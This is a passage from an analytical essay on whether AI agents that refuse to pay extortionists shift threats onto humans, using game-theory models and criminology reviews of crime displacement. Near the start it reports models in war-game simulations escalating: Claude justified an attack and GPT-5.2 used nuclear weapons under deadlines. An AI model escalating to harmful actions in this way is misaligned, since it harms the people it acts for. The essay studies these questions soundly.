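The same reasoning supports a policy of never paying extortionists, since giving in once encourages more threats. But it only justifies refusing to give in, and Claude used it to justify an attack. A treasury agent that can only decline a payment has little room to make this mistake. If it could also freeze a suspect's accounts or publish their name, it might provoke the attack on the customers that a quiet refusal would have avoided.

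Payne's games differ from extortion in ways that probably made compliance less likely. The 28 actions were mostly attacks already under way, whereas the target of an extortion demand can still hope to prevent the harm by complying. The games also rewarded holding territory, so a player that conceded could lose the game.

GPT-5.2 also played differently in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. Still, extortionists often set deadlines, and a model that seems restrained in a test without one may behave differently when time is short.

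Chance can also skew the results of small simulations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, with no live opponent. It asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. If the models in Payne's games are similarly inconsistent, a second tournament could produce a count noticeably different from 4 in 28.

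Inconsistency weakens a model's resistance to threats. A model that refuses nine threats in ten will usually pass a single test. But if its answers are independent, an extortionist who can make the same threat ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one payment. Whether the extortion is profitable depends on what each attempt costs.

The models' answers also depended on whom they were advising. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of the eight chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. A model that resists threats on behalf of a bank may therefore not do so for a hospital or a family. An extortionist who noticed the difference could use it to choose a target.

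### Developers' published rules

A developer could let extortionists know about a policy of refusal by publishing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, so a commitment in it could affect both how Claude behaves and what outsiders expect.

A commitment to refuse threats could rest on a decision theory that favours refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that Claude's constitution does not explicitly discuss functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Like updateless decision theory, it can favour refusal when the extortionist predicted the agent's answer before deciding whether to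 make the threat. Claude may refuse threats for other reasons, but an extortionist cannot find this one in the constitution.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. A company could use its place in that chain to tell its treasury agent never to pay under threat. Extortionists would then need to know what that company had told its agent, which they could not learn from OpenAI's general rules. The *Model Spec* also acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. An extortionist who reads a rule against paying may therefore still think a threat is worth trying, particularly if it takes little effort. Repeated public tests in which the model refused to pay would be more convincing than the rule alone.

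### No choice of targets

None of these experiments let an attacker choose among targets. Oesterheld and colleagues used written threats with no live extortionist, and Jensen and colleagues used no opponent. Payne's models could fight only one rival state, and Smith and colleagues tested their agents only in pairs.

The scheduling results suggest how much an attacker could gain by choosing its target. An attacker that faced the three target models equally often would average about 0.56 points with coercion. One that could pick its target, and knew how each model responded, would choose Gemma every time and average about 0.79. Threats would then shift from Claude Sonnet's users to Gemma's.

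## How an extortionist chooses a target

Outside a scheduling test, an extortionist choosing a target has to consider how much each one can pay and how hard it is to reach, as well as how likely it is to give in. A simple model of this choice makes predictions that we can test against evidence about crime.

### The expected gain from a threat

Suppose an extortionist demands an amount *D* from a target whose compliance probability is *p*. Finding and approaching the target costs *s*, and carrying out the threat costs *c*. If the extortionist always carries out a refused threat, then

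expected gain = *pD* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *s*

The threat is worth making only if *p* is above the break-even point, (*c* + *s*) ÷ (*D* + *c*).

In Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and would lose $500 by pressing a button that destroys his money. If finding and approaching a target costs her another $100, and she presses the button whenever Bob refuses, she breaks even when the probability that he pays is 600 ÷ 1,500, or 0.4.

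| Target | Compliance probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 0.6 | $600 − $200 − $100 = $300 |
| Threat-resistant AI | 0 | $0 − $500 − $100 = −$600 |
| Fairly compliant human | 0.5 | $500 − $250 − $100 = $150 |
| Less compliant human | 0.35 | $350 − $325 − $100 = −$75 |

An extortionist with time for one threat chooses the ordinary AI. If its owner makes it threat-resistant, the extortionist threatens the fairly compliant human instead, but gives up if only the less compliant one is available. When the costs and the demand are the same for everyone, the people newly at risk are those whose probability of complying is between 0.4 and 0.6. Anyone above 0.6 was already a better target than the AI, and anyone below 0.4 still isn't worth threatening.

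The extortionist can also lower the demand, which may make it worthwhile to threaten a target who seems safe at a higher one. If the less compliant human would pay $800 with probability 0.5, threatening that person nets an average of $400 − $250 − $100 = $50.

Retaliation raises *c*. Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it after an attack, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 and the break-even point rises to about 0.74. Even a target that pays 60% of the time is then not worth threatening. Baumann suspects that the risk of retaliation, including prosecution, is one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. A police force that pursues every extortionist raises *c* for all targets at once, so it gives extortionists no reason to switch targets.

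### How many threats can one extortionist make?

An extortionist who could make unlimited threats would already be threatening the fairly compliant human, because each such threat brings in $150 whatever happens with the AI. Protecting the AI would cost the extortionist $300 and put nobody else in danger. This kind of displacement requires a limited resource, such as time, staff or accomplices, that the extortionist had been using on the AI.

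Suppose there are 50 ordinary AIs and 50 fairly compliant humans, and extortionists can threaten each of them at most once a month. All the AIs then become threat-resistant.

| Threats possible per month | Threats against AIs before | Threats against humans before | Threats against humans after | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 100 or more | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

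How many targets a real attacker can take on depends on the attacker's methods. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, distinguishes scalable attacks, such as bulk phishing emails, from attacks that need separate work on each victim. Doubling the number of people who receive a phishing email adds very little to its cost, so the sender has no reason to choose among recipients. Someone who researches a victim's school or pets to guess a password has to be selective. The threat to the treasury agent's customers is of the second kind, at least if the extortionist means to carry it out, because somebody has to visit the addresses.

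The shortage may also come later, when the extortionist collects the money. According to Herley, thieves can steal bank passwords in bulk but struggle to turn them into cash, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. They rely on "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and forward it in a way that can't be reversed, and each mule is useful only once or twice. An extortionist who could safely collect six payments a month would need ten threats against ordinary AIs, or 12 against fairly compliant humans. If the AIs stopped paying, 12 threats against humans would replace the ten against AIs, so the displaced share would be 1.2.

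### Leaving extortion

An extortionist may have a better option than earning $150 from threatening a human. Suppose 100 people each make one threat against an ordinary AI, and 30 of them could earn between $150 and $300 from other work in the same time. When the AIs stop paying, those 30 leave extortion and the other 70 turn to humans, so the displaced share is 0.7. Some of the 30 may take up fraud, which is also displacement, though its victims are not threatened.

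*Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) describes a more gradual exit from theft. In its model, thieves keep breaking into houses until the effort of entering one more outweighs what they expect to find there. When households in general become harder to rob, each thief breaks into fewer of them.

This conclusion assumes that extortionists value every dollar equally. But an extortionist who must raise $3,000 a month to repay a debt will make 10 threats when each brings in $300 and 20 when each brings in $150. The displaced share is then 2. Lower returns therefore make some extortionists quit and may make others send more threats, and we would need evidence to tell which effect is larger.

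### Skills and information that do not transfer

*Displacement*, Hesseling's review of the criminological literature, reports that offenders are most likely to switch when other targets are familiar or the new crime resembles the old one in its opportunities, costs and rewards. In the model, an unfamiliar target has a higher *s*. If an extortionist who knows how to threaten AI agents had to spend $300 to find and approach the fairly compliant human, the extortionist would lose $50 on average.

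An extortionist can most easily switch to someone who cares about the same stake. The stolen customer addresses are nearly useless against an unrelated company, but they work as well against the finance director as they did against the treasury agent. The extortionist is therefore more likely to move to someone else in the same company than to a stranger.

Timing matters for the same reason. An extortionist who learns of the agent's policy only after stealing the addresses has already spent the $100 and can't recover it. The break-even point for threatening the finance director falls to 500 ÷ 1,500, or about 0.33. The extortionist would never have chosen a director with a compliance probability of 0.35 at the start, but threatening that director now yields an average gain of $25. So a refusal policy that becomes known late could endanger people whom extortionists would have left alone had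 they known about it earlier.

### Bluffs and examples

Many extortionists don't carry out their threats when the target refuses. For a pure bluffer, *c* drops out of the formula and the break-even point is *s* ÷ *D*, which is 0.1 with the same numbers. Threatening the less compliant human now earns $250 on average. Threatening a threat-resistant AI still loses money, but only $100. If bluffing is common, extortionists can profitably threaten a much larger part of the population when the AIs stop paying. This may not last, because people who hear about empty threats become less likely to pay.

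An extortionist may instead attack a refuser to frighten others. Baumann expects an attack's effects on the extortionist's reputation to be harmful more often than helpful, though he thinks this is far from clear. Suppose that attacking one threat-resistant company costs the extortionist $600 and raises the compliance probability of ten less compliant humans from 0.35 to 0.45. Threatening each of them now earns $75 on average instead of losing $75, and the $750 from all ten more than covers the attack. Under these conditions, a target that never pays can still be worth threatening, and the harm to the other targets is added to the harm to the company instead of replacing it.

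Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with terrorists. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), they found that the policy works if the pledge is credible, both sides are fully informed, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough on security to stop them from taking hostages successfully. The 2003 article considers all of these assumptions doubtful in practice. For example, terrorists may value publicity or martyrdom even when negotiations fail. An extortionist who only wants money comes closer to gaining only from concessions, unless carrying out one attack makes the next threat more believable.

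### When extortionists cannot tell who will pay

Everything so far assumes that an extortionist knows which AIs are threat-resistant. Suppose instead that resistant and ordinary AIs look alike, and that a share *r* of them are resistant. An AI chosen at random then gives in with probability 0.6 × (1 − *r*), and threatening it earns the extortionist an average of 300 − 900*r* dollars. If more than a third of the AIs are resistant, threatening one at random loses money on average, so the extortionist no longer has a financial reason to threaten any of them, including the ordinary AIs that would still give in most of the time.

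*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) derives the same kind of threshold for online fraud. If each viable victim brings a net gain *G* and each failed attempt costs *C*, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of viable victims exceeds *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*). Threatening an ordinary AI earns the extortionist $300 on average and threatening a resistant one costs $600, so at least two thirds of the AIs must be ordinary for the extortionist to break even by threatening all of them.

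Hiding which AIs are resistant can protect the other AIs while exposing humans to more threats, because an extortionist can usually tell humans from AIs. If each fairly compliant human is worth $150 to an extortionist with limited capacity, the extortionist will switch to humans once more than one sixth of the AIs are resistant, well before threats against AIs become unprofitable.

The one-third threshold also depends on how much a failed threat costs the extortionist. One who only bluffs loses just $100 on a resistant AI and makes $500 on average from an ordinary one, so bluffing stays profitable unless more than five sixths of AIs are resistant. Automation could raise the required share further by making threats cheaper to send.

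In practice, extortionists are somewhat selective. In Herley's model, attackers score everyone on observable traits, such as address or job, and attack only the people who score well. In one of his examples, a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs, and the scores rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the attacker does best by attacking 24.6% of the population, which reaches 81.8% of the viable victims. If only one in 100 is viable, the attacker does best by attacking about 1.6% of the population, which reaches about a third of them. Successful attacks therefore fall from 82 per 1,000 people to three or four, a much steeper drop than the tenfold fall in viable victims. Attackers also learn whom to choose from the victims they find, so learning becomes harder as victims become rarer.

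Careless people can benefit from other people's caution. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but that finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the information is worth. Because most accounts wouldn't open this way, the attack isn't worthwhile, which protects the few that would. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who work on victims one at a time need wealth to be both visible and concentrated in a few people. A finance director's job title and employer may signal that kind of wealth.

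Extortionists can also get payers to identify themselves. Herley thinks fraudsters mention Nigeria because the story puts off everyone except the most gullible, so they spend time only on people likely to pay. An extortionist could similarly send a vague threat to 1,000 companies and pursue only the few whose agents ask how to pay. A threat-resistant AI that ignores the message reveals its policy with almost no effort from the extortionist. Hidden protection therefore works only if ordinary and resistant AIs respond to threats in the same way, as well as looking the same from the outside.

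### A commitment that deters must be known

A policy of refusing threats deters only extortionists who know about it, but if they know exactly which targets refuse, they also know which don't. Refusal could deter them without exposing the other targets if they knew how common it was but not who refused. In Shavell's model, thieves learn from experience that houses tend to have safes, but they can't see from the street whether a particular house has one. A trade association could try to reproduce this by publishing the audited share of its members' treasury agents that refuse threats, while keeping secret which ones do.

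If a group of companies kept its use of threat-resistant agents hidden, each member would be tempted to reveal its own protection. Shavell notes that a car owner with a hidden alarm can make it visible by putting a sticker in the window, and has good reason to, because thieves then choose another car. If people without alarms can get the same sticker, it soon stops indicating which cars have one. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, report that the economist Richard Zeckhauser fitted his house with a sham alarm, a panel with a little red light, and still believed in it after buying a real one. If enough companies falsely claim to use threat-resistant agents, extortionists will again have to guess which companies are protected.

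Visible protection also has a drawback for the owner. *Private protection against crime when property value is private information* (Baumann and Friehe, 2013) finds that visible precautions can reveal that there is something worth stealing. Owners may then protect themselves too little, even though protection would send thieves elsewhere. (This is the economist Florian Baumann, not the Tobias Baumann who wrote about surrogate goals.) In *Hide or Show?* (Baumann, Denter and Friehe, 2019), owners choose whether thieves can see their defences. An equilibrium with visible defences always exists, while one in which everybody hides them exists only under restrictive conditions. So companies left to themselves would probably advertise their defences, even where secrecy would protect more people.

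### Why owners protect themselves too much or too little

*Private security and the public safety* (Clotfelter, 1978) gave an early analysis of this conflict between one potential victim and the rest. Shavell developed it by distinguishing three effects of a precaution. Diversion sends a thief to another house. Theft reduction means a thief who breaks in gets away with less. Deterrence means thieves steal less often overall, which happens only when many households protect themselves.

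| Whose costs count | Effects that count as benefits |
|---|---|
| One owner, hidden precaution | Theft reduction |
| One owner, visible precaution | Theft reduction and diversion |
| All owners together | Theft reduction and deterrence |
| Everyone, including thieves | Deterrence |

When thieves can't see which owners have taken precautions, owners spend less on protection than they would if they decided together, because no single owner noticeably affects how often thieves steal. Suppose a safe costs $80 and reduces its owner's expected loss by $50, so no owner would buy one alone. If everyone bought one, break-ins would become rarer and each owner would save another $100, for a net gain of $70.

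Owners may spend too little on visible precautions if these mainly deter crime, or too much if they mainly divert it to others. Kunreuther and Heal's discussion of burglar alarms shows how overspending can happen. Suppose a burglar robs one of the ten houses on a street each year, chosen at random, and takes $10,000. Each household expects to lose $1,000 a year, so nobody buys an alarm that costs $1,050 a year. Then an insurer makes one household install an alarm and put up a sign. The other nine now expect to lose about $1,111 each, so the alarm is worth buying, and each purchase raises the risk to the remaining houses. Eventually the street spends $10,500 a year to prevent a loss of $10,000, and the burglar may move to the next street.

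*Private Security* (Hui-Wen and Png, 1994) likewise finds that security spending by one potential victim leads others to spend more. It also finds that extra security is more likely to divert crime, and less likely to deter it, when the property is more valuable or other victims are easier to find. Extortion follows the same pattern. Doubling the demand to $2,000 lowers the break-even compliance probability from 0.4 to 0.24, and cutting the cost of search to $10 lowers it to 0.34. Either change leaves more people worth threatening after the AIs stop paying.

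Economists disagree less about visible protection than these cases might suggest. In *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, van Ypersele and Hotte (2005) conclude that one owner's visible protection always harms others. This is compatible with Shavell's finding that owners may buy too little of it, because protection bought jointly can deter crime that a single purchase only moves. Van Ypersele and Hotte also find that if crime becomes less rewarding in general, a victim is worse off when protection is visible and better off when it is hidden. In *Property crime and private protection allocation within cities*, Decreuse, Mongrain and Van Ypersele model criminals who can pay to compare victims before choosing. Comparing is most worthwhile in rich neighbourhoods, so households there compete to be better protected than their neighbours, which drives criminals towards poorer areas. Large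 companies that compete to advertise the treasury agents least willing to give in could similarly drive extortionists towards small companies.

*“Eggshell” Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that displacing crime can reduce the total harm it does, because the people whom crime hurts most tend to take the most precautions. This applies to threat-resistant AI only if its adopters are the ones extortion would hurt most. Early adopters are more likely to be companies that can afford AI agents, and a company can usually absorb a payment that would ruin a family.

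Two differences between theft and extortion make Shavell's results harder to apply. First, a safe helps its owner even if nobody knows about it, since a burglar who gets in finds less to take. A secret policy of refusal may hurt a company, because it doesn't prevent the threat and may lead to an attack that payment would have avoided. Unless refusing costs less than paying even for a single threat, a company has little reason to adopt such a policy secretly, so hidden threat resistance will be even scarcer than hidden safes. Second, Shavell leaves stolen goods out of the social cost of theft because they only change hands. So does an extortion payment, but nobody gains when an attack injures a customer, so preventing attacks is worth more than his formula for theft would allow.

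### Targets who share a stake

Kunreuther and Heal's paper is mainly about interdependent security, where one party's safety depends on what others do. It discusses burglar alarms only as a side issue. In the central example, two airlines each decide whether to spend $185 per trip on screening bags. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing $1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags, and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline, which can't check transferred bags.

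If one airline screens, the other does better by screening too, because it pays $185 to avoid an expected loss of $200. If neither screens, each expects to lose $280. An airline that started screening alone would pay $185 and still face an expected loss of $100 from the other's bags, for a total of $285, so neither wants to start. Both airlines screening and neither screening are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither airline can gain by changing course alone, although the second costs each airline about one and a half times as much as the first. With the same risks, both equilibria exist whenever screening costs between $180 and $200.

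One party's protection makes the others more willing to protect themselves, both on the street with burglar alarms and at the airlines, but for different reasons. A visible alarm sends the burglar to the unprotected houses, whereas an airline that screens its bags makes the other airline safer too. Two companies with separate customers are like the houses, because an extortionist who can't profit from one can threaten the other. The treasury agent and the finance director are more like the airlines, because both are responsible for the same customers. If the director might still pay, a refusal policy for the agent does little to protect those customers, and the company may decide the policy isn't worth having. The company would gain much more by binding both of them to refuse.

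The comparison with the airlines has limits, because an extortionist, unlike a bomb, chooses a target. Sharing a stake can also make extortion harder. Baumann imagines someone who threatens ten people with the same values at once. Each has a reason to refuse and hope the others pay, and paying may not prevent the attack, because someone else may refuse.

Kunreuther and Heal suggest several ways out of the bad equilibrium, including fines, regulation and industry rules. For example, an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to turn away bags from airlines that don't. In a later, more general model, also called *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther identify the smallest group whose decision to invest would lead everyone else to follow, and show that it is also the cheapest group to persuade. Within one company, that group may include only the people with authority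 to make payments. It would be much harder to assemble across an economy, particularly if the first to refuse attract attacks meant to frighten the rest.

### Conditions for displacement and deterrence

Displacement is more likely when:

- extortionists can make only a limited number of threats, and the protected AIs were their best targets;
- extortionists can see who refuses, and the remaining targets are above the break-even point;
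- someone else can pay to protect the same stake, so the information behind the threat keeps its value;
- demands are large, and searching for targets and bluffing are cheap.

Deterrence is more likely when:

- extortionists know that refusal is common but can't tell who refuses, even by sending a trial threat;
- refusal becomes known before extortionists spend money on preparing a threat;
- the remaining targets rarely pay, or threatening them takes new skills;
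- extortionists have better ways to earn a living;
- the law or other retaliation makes attacks expensive whoever the target is.

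## What reviews of crime prevention found about displacement

Criminologists have tested for displacement hundreds of times, usually after someone made a place harder to rob or sent more police to it. They have found it less often than we would expect if deterred burglars usually moved on to the next house. But most of the time they were looking for crime that had moved to nearby streets, and an extortionist who gives up on a treasury agent is more likely to switch to another person or method than to move somewhere nearby.

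### How an evaluation detects displacement

A typical evaluation counts crimes in three areas before and after one of them receives new protection. The second area is nearby and might receive displaced crime. The third, the comparison area, is similar but too far away for the protection to affect it. If crime falls by 10% in the comparison area, the evaluator assumes that it would have fallen by 10% in the other two without the new protection.

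Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, combined these counts in the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ. If *P*, *N* and *C* are the numbers of crimes in the protected, nearby and comparison areas, and 1 and 2 mean before and after, then

WDQ = (*N*₂/*C*₂ − *N*₁/*C*₁) ÷ (*P*₂/*C*₂ − *P*₁/*C*₁)

Dividing by *C* removes the general trend. If the protection worked, a negative WDQ suggests displacement and a positive one suggests diffusion of benefits. Below −1, displacement has cancelled out the whole gain. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by *C*₂ turns both into numbers of crimes, which shows that the WDQ is the displaced share with its sign reversed.

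| | Protected area | Nearby area | Comparison area | WDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement (invented figures) | 30 → 20 | 10 → 12 | 30 → 25 | −0.73 |
| Diffusion (Lancashire, England) | 207 → 110 | 178 → 157 | 308 → 318 | 0.26 |

The invented figures come from *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018). Crime fell by a sixth in the comparison area, so without the protection we would expect 25 crimes in the protected area and 8.33 nearby. The protected area had 20, five fewer than expected, and the nearby area had 12, about 3.67 more than expected. The displaced share is 3.67 ÷ 5, or about 0.73.

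The second row is a real project in a poor neighbourhood of mostly rented homes, where police combined enforcement with better lighting, stronger fences and youth work. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* gives the counts. Crime rose slightly in the comparison area, so we would expect about 214 crimes in the protected area and 184 nearby. There were about 104 fewer than that in the first and 27 fewer in the second. The project therefore prevented about 131 crimes, a fifth of them outside the area it covered. (The guide prints a WDQ of 0.411, but its own counts give 0.26.)

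Small counts make the WDQ unreliable. Wheeler and Ratcliffe propose a different measure that adds a fourth area as a comparison for the nearby one and estimates how much the result could vary by chance. In their invented example, the net effect is four fewer crimes, with a standard error of about 12, so chance alone could easily produce it. If each of the four areas had only about five crimes, the net fall would have to exceed 12 to be statistically significant, which is more than the ten or so crimes in the protected and nearby areas combined. Multimillion-dollar extortion demands are probably rare in any one group of companies, so an evaluation of threat-resistant AI could easily miss real displacement.

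### What the reviews counted

Early reviews suggested that displacement was usually limited. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, John Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993 and found little or no displacement in 91% of them. Hesseling's 1994 review covered 55 studies and found that 40% reported no displacement at all. The two figures are compatible because Eck's 91% includes studies in which some crime moved, but less than the protection had prevented.

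The most cited figures come from Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the circumstances that make a crime easy, such as by adding locks, lighting or cameras. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations, 26% showed displacement, 27% showed diffusion, and nearly half showed neither. Only 13 of the evaluations had figures that allowed a quantitative estimate. In those, any displacement was on average smaller than the gain from the protection.

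The percentages look different when we separate the kinds of displacement. The published breakdown covers 572 tests:

| What might change | Tests | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Kind of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |

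Diffusion was more common than displacement only for changes of place. Across the other 300 tests, evaluators found displacement in 28% and diffusion in 17%. The conclusion that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement therefore depends on changes of place, which matter least for extortion. Changes of target, which matter most, had one of the highest rates of displacement. That rate may be high partly because evaluators look for a change of target mainly when they already suspect one. The breakdown has no row for changes of perpetrator.

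All these figures are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each test contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the studies had designs too weak to establish whether either had occurred. The percentages also count small and large shifts equally, so the finding of displacement in 26% of tests is not an estimate of the share of prevented crimes that moved.

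CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports much higher percentages. Its review of studies published up to March 2021 found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure it (55%), and signs of diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). The percentages differ mainly because CREST counted whole studies, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each test within a study. CREST counts a study that tests for several kinds of displacement as positive if it finds any one of them. If a study runs three independent tests, each with a 26% chance of showing displacement, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will. CREST also included police patrols, which account for many of its cases of displacement, while Guerette and Bowers left out evaluations of targeted police tactics.

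CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but its two percentages don't establish this, because they come from different numbers of studies and researchers who noticed crime falling nearby may have been more inclined to measure and report diffusion. CREST also has very little evidence on other kinds of displacement. In the only study that suggested a change of target, burglary of homes fell and burglary of businesses rose after a scheme to mark property in homes. Three studies found a change of tactics, two after people fitted better door security and one among pirates after ships and waters were better guarded. One study, of the port of Rotterdam, found a change of perpetrator.

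Later reviews have mostly confirmed that crime seldom moves to nearby places. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, looked at areas larger than the usual few blocks, in case crime was moving further than earlier researchers had checked. They found 43 studies, and the 20 with figures they could combine showed no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, examined 17 systematic reviews of prevention focused on particular places and concluded that it does not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. They also note that none of the studies in the 2014 review was a randomised trial. Several of these reviews include some of the same evaluations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

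### The Jersey City study

Most evaluators check for displacement only after establishing that a project worked, and often with poorly suited data. *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006) reported a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, designed mainly to detect displacement. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) summarises the results. The researchers chose crimes that people commit for money, assuming that offenders would feel pressure to continue, and selected one area known for prostitution and another for drugs and violence. Police worked intensively in each target area but gave no extra attention to two zones around it, one adjacent and one further out. Officers who made arrests in those zones had to justify them.

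Trained observers made more than 6,000 observations, each covering a single block for 20 minutes. In the first month, visible prostitution fell by almost 70% in its target area. It also fell in both surrounding zones, by 38% to 64% after adjustment for citywide trends, depending on the zone and period. Drug activity fell by 55% in its target area in the first month. It also fell by a large percentage in the surrounding zones, but it had started so low there that the falls were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

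Interviews with people arrested in the target areas support these counts. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six of the 51 people arrested at the drug site (11.8%) said they had moved elsewhere. More stayed and changed methods, for example by arranging to meet clients in advance instead of waiting on the street. A study that counted only street crime would have recorded this as a pure success. Weisburd and colleagues think the change may still have been an improvement, because it reduced disorder on the street and probably the total amount of crime.

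The study has two weaknesses as a guide to extortion. First, both of its sites were markets in which sellers need to meet customers. The researchers had planned a third site, for burglary, but dropped it because the police did not carry out the plan consistently. Second, part of the diffusion probably came from arrests. Some offenders who had worked in both the target area and the surrounding zones were in jail, so crime fell in both. By contrast, a treasury agent that refuses to pay leaves the extortionist free to threaten someone else.

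### Why offenders stop

Moving elsewhere takes effort, and many offenders commit a crime only because it is easy. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a street prostitution market in London that police broke up by closing roads and patrolling heavily. Researchers found little sign that the women went to other areas. Many had done the work because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up when it became harder.

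Offenders also know only a few places well, such as the streets near their homes, jobs and friends, where they know how to enter and leave without attracting attention. Crime should therefore be less likely to move to places further from this territory, a prediction criminologists call "familiarity decay". In Jersey City, the best alternative sites already belonged to other drug dealers. One man told the researchers, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in", and said that people who tried got killed.

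The deterrence Clarke and Weisburd described helps explain why crime also fell in the surrounding zones. The Jersey City offenders didn't know where the police operation ended or how long it would last, and a dealer who saw extra police on one block could reasonably expect them on the next.

Burglars' own accounts suggest that a large minority, and perhaps a majority, would look for another target if something stopped them. Bennett and Wright's *Constraints to Burglary* (1984) drew on interviews with 128 convicted burglars in southern England. Of those asked what they did when something prevented a burglary, 43% said they would seek another target. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and committed no more crimes that day.

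In a later American survey of 422 jailed burglars in three states, about 60% said that an alarm would make them look for another target (Blevins, Kuhns and Lee, *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective*, 2012). The alarm industry funded the research (UNC Charlotte, *Through the eyes of a burglar*, 2013). The gap between 43% and 60% could have many causes, including the different countries and decades. One possibility is that most of the American burglars checked for an alarm before starting, when switching to another house would have been easy.

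Neither percentage measures the share of burglaries that were displaced. That share could be lower, because a burglar who intends to find another house may not find a suitable one, or higher, because a burglar who finds easier houses may burgle several. Jailed burglars may also differ from those the police never catch.

In the American survey, burglars who planned carefully were especially likely to say they would seek another target, but only about 12% of the sample typically planned their burglaries, and 41% usually acted on the spur of the moment. Someone who steals a company's customer records and works out whom to threaten is more like the planners. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also expects career criminals, and people who offend for money, to switch more readily than opportunists. A survey of professional extortionists might therefore produce a higher figure than 43% or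 60%.

### How far the findings apply to extortion

The strongest evidence in these reviews shows that crime usually doesn't move to the next few streets during the months researchers monitor. Distance is part of the reason, but it doesn't limit online extortionists. They can threaten a company on another continent as easily as one in the same city, and rival gangs don't control who can email its finance director. The short follow-up also matters, because most evaluators would mistake an extortionist who needed a year to develop a new method for one who had quit.

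The reviews may also undercount displacement, because some offenders switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. They also provide little evidence about the harm ratio because, as CREST notes, researchers rarely compare the severity of displaced and prevented crimes.

Evaluators could apply the WDQ to extortion, since the three areas need not be places. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says they can also be systems, groups of businesses or other targets. For threat-resistant AI, the protected group might be companies that have adopted it, and the "nearby" group might be their finance directors or similar companies with ordinary agents. A comparison group that online extortionists can't reach would be much harder to find.

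Suppose that three groups of companies each receive 100 threats a year and would continue to do so without new protection. The first group adopts threat-resistant agents, and threats against it fall to 40. Extortionists make ten more threats against the second group, which the evaluator has chosen as their likeliest alternative, and 20 more against the third, which is the comparison group. Of the 60 threats that the first group avoids, 30 have moved to the other groups, so the true displaced share is 0.5. But the evaluator sees threats rise by 20% in the comparison group and assumes they would have risen by 20% everywhere. The first group then appears to have received 80 fewer threats than expected and the second group ten fewer, so the WDQ is 10 ÷ 80, or about 0.13. The evaluator therefore mistakes displacement for diffusion, because some of the displaced threats went to the comparison group.

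The best reply to these doubts is that offenders may lack the knowledge or skill to switch crimes, even where distance doesn't stop them. One woman in the Jersey City study tried to switch from prostitution to selling drugs, but used the drugs herself and fell out with her supplier. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that offenders had moved to other crimes that seemed plausible substitutes. Cheque fraud is closer to extortion than street dealing is, because it takes some skill and doesn't tie the offender to one street corner. An extortionist who knows how to put pressure on AI agents may likewise be bad at frightening a person over the telephone.

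This reply is persuasive when the alternative target is very different from the original, but less so when the two are similar. If an extortionist has learned how one supplier's treasury agent responds to threats, the most familiar alternative is another company that uses the same agent without the new policy. Even if that company is in a different country, extorting it takes much the same skills and information. Where new skills are needed, the time it takes to learn them may only delay displacement until after a typical evaluation has ended.

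## Car and home protection: diversion or deterrence?

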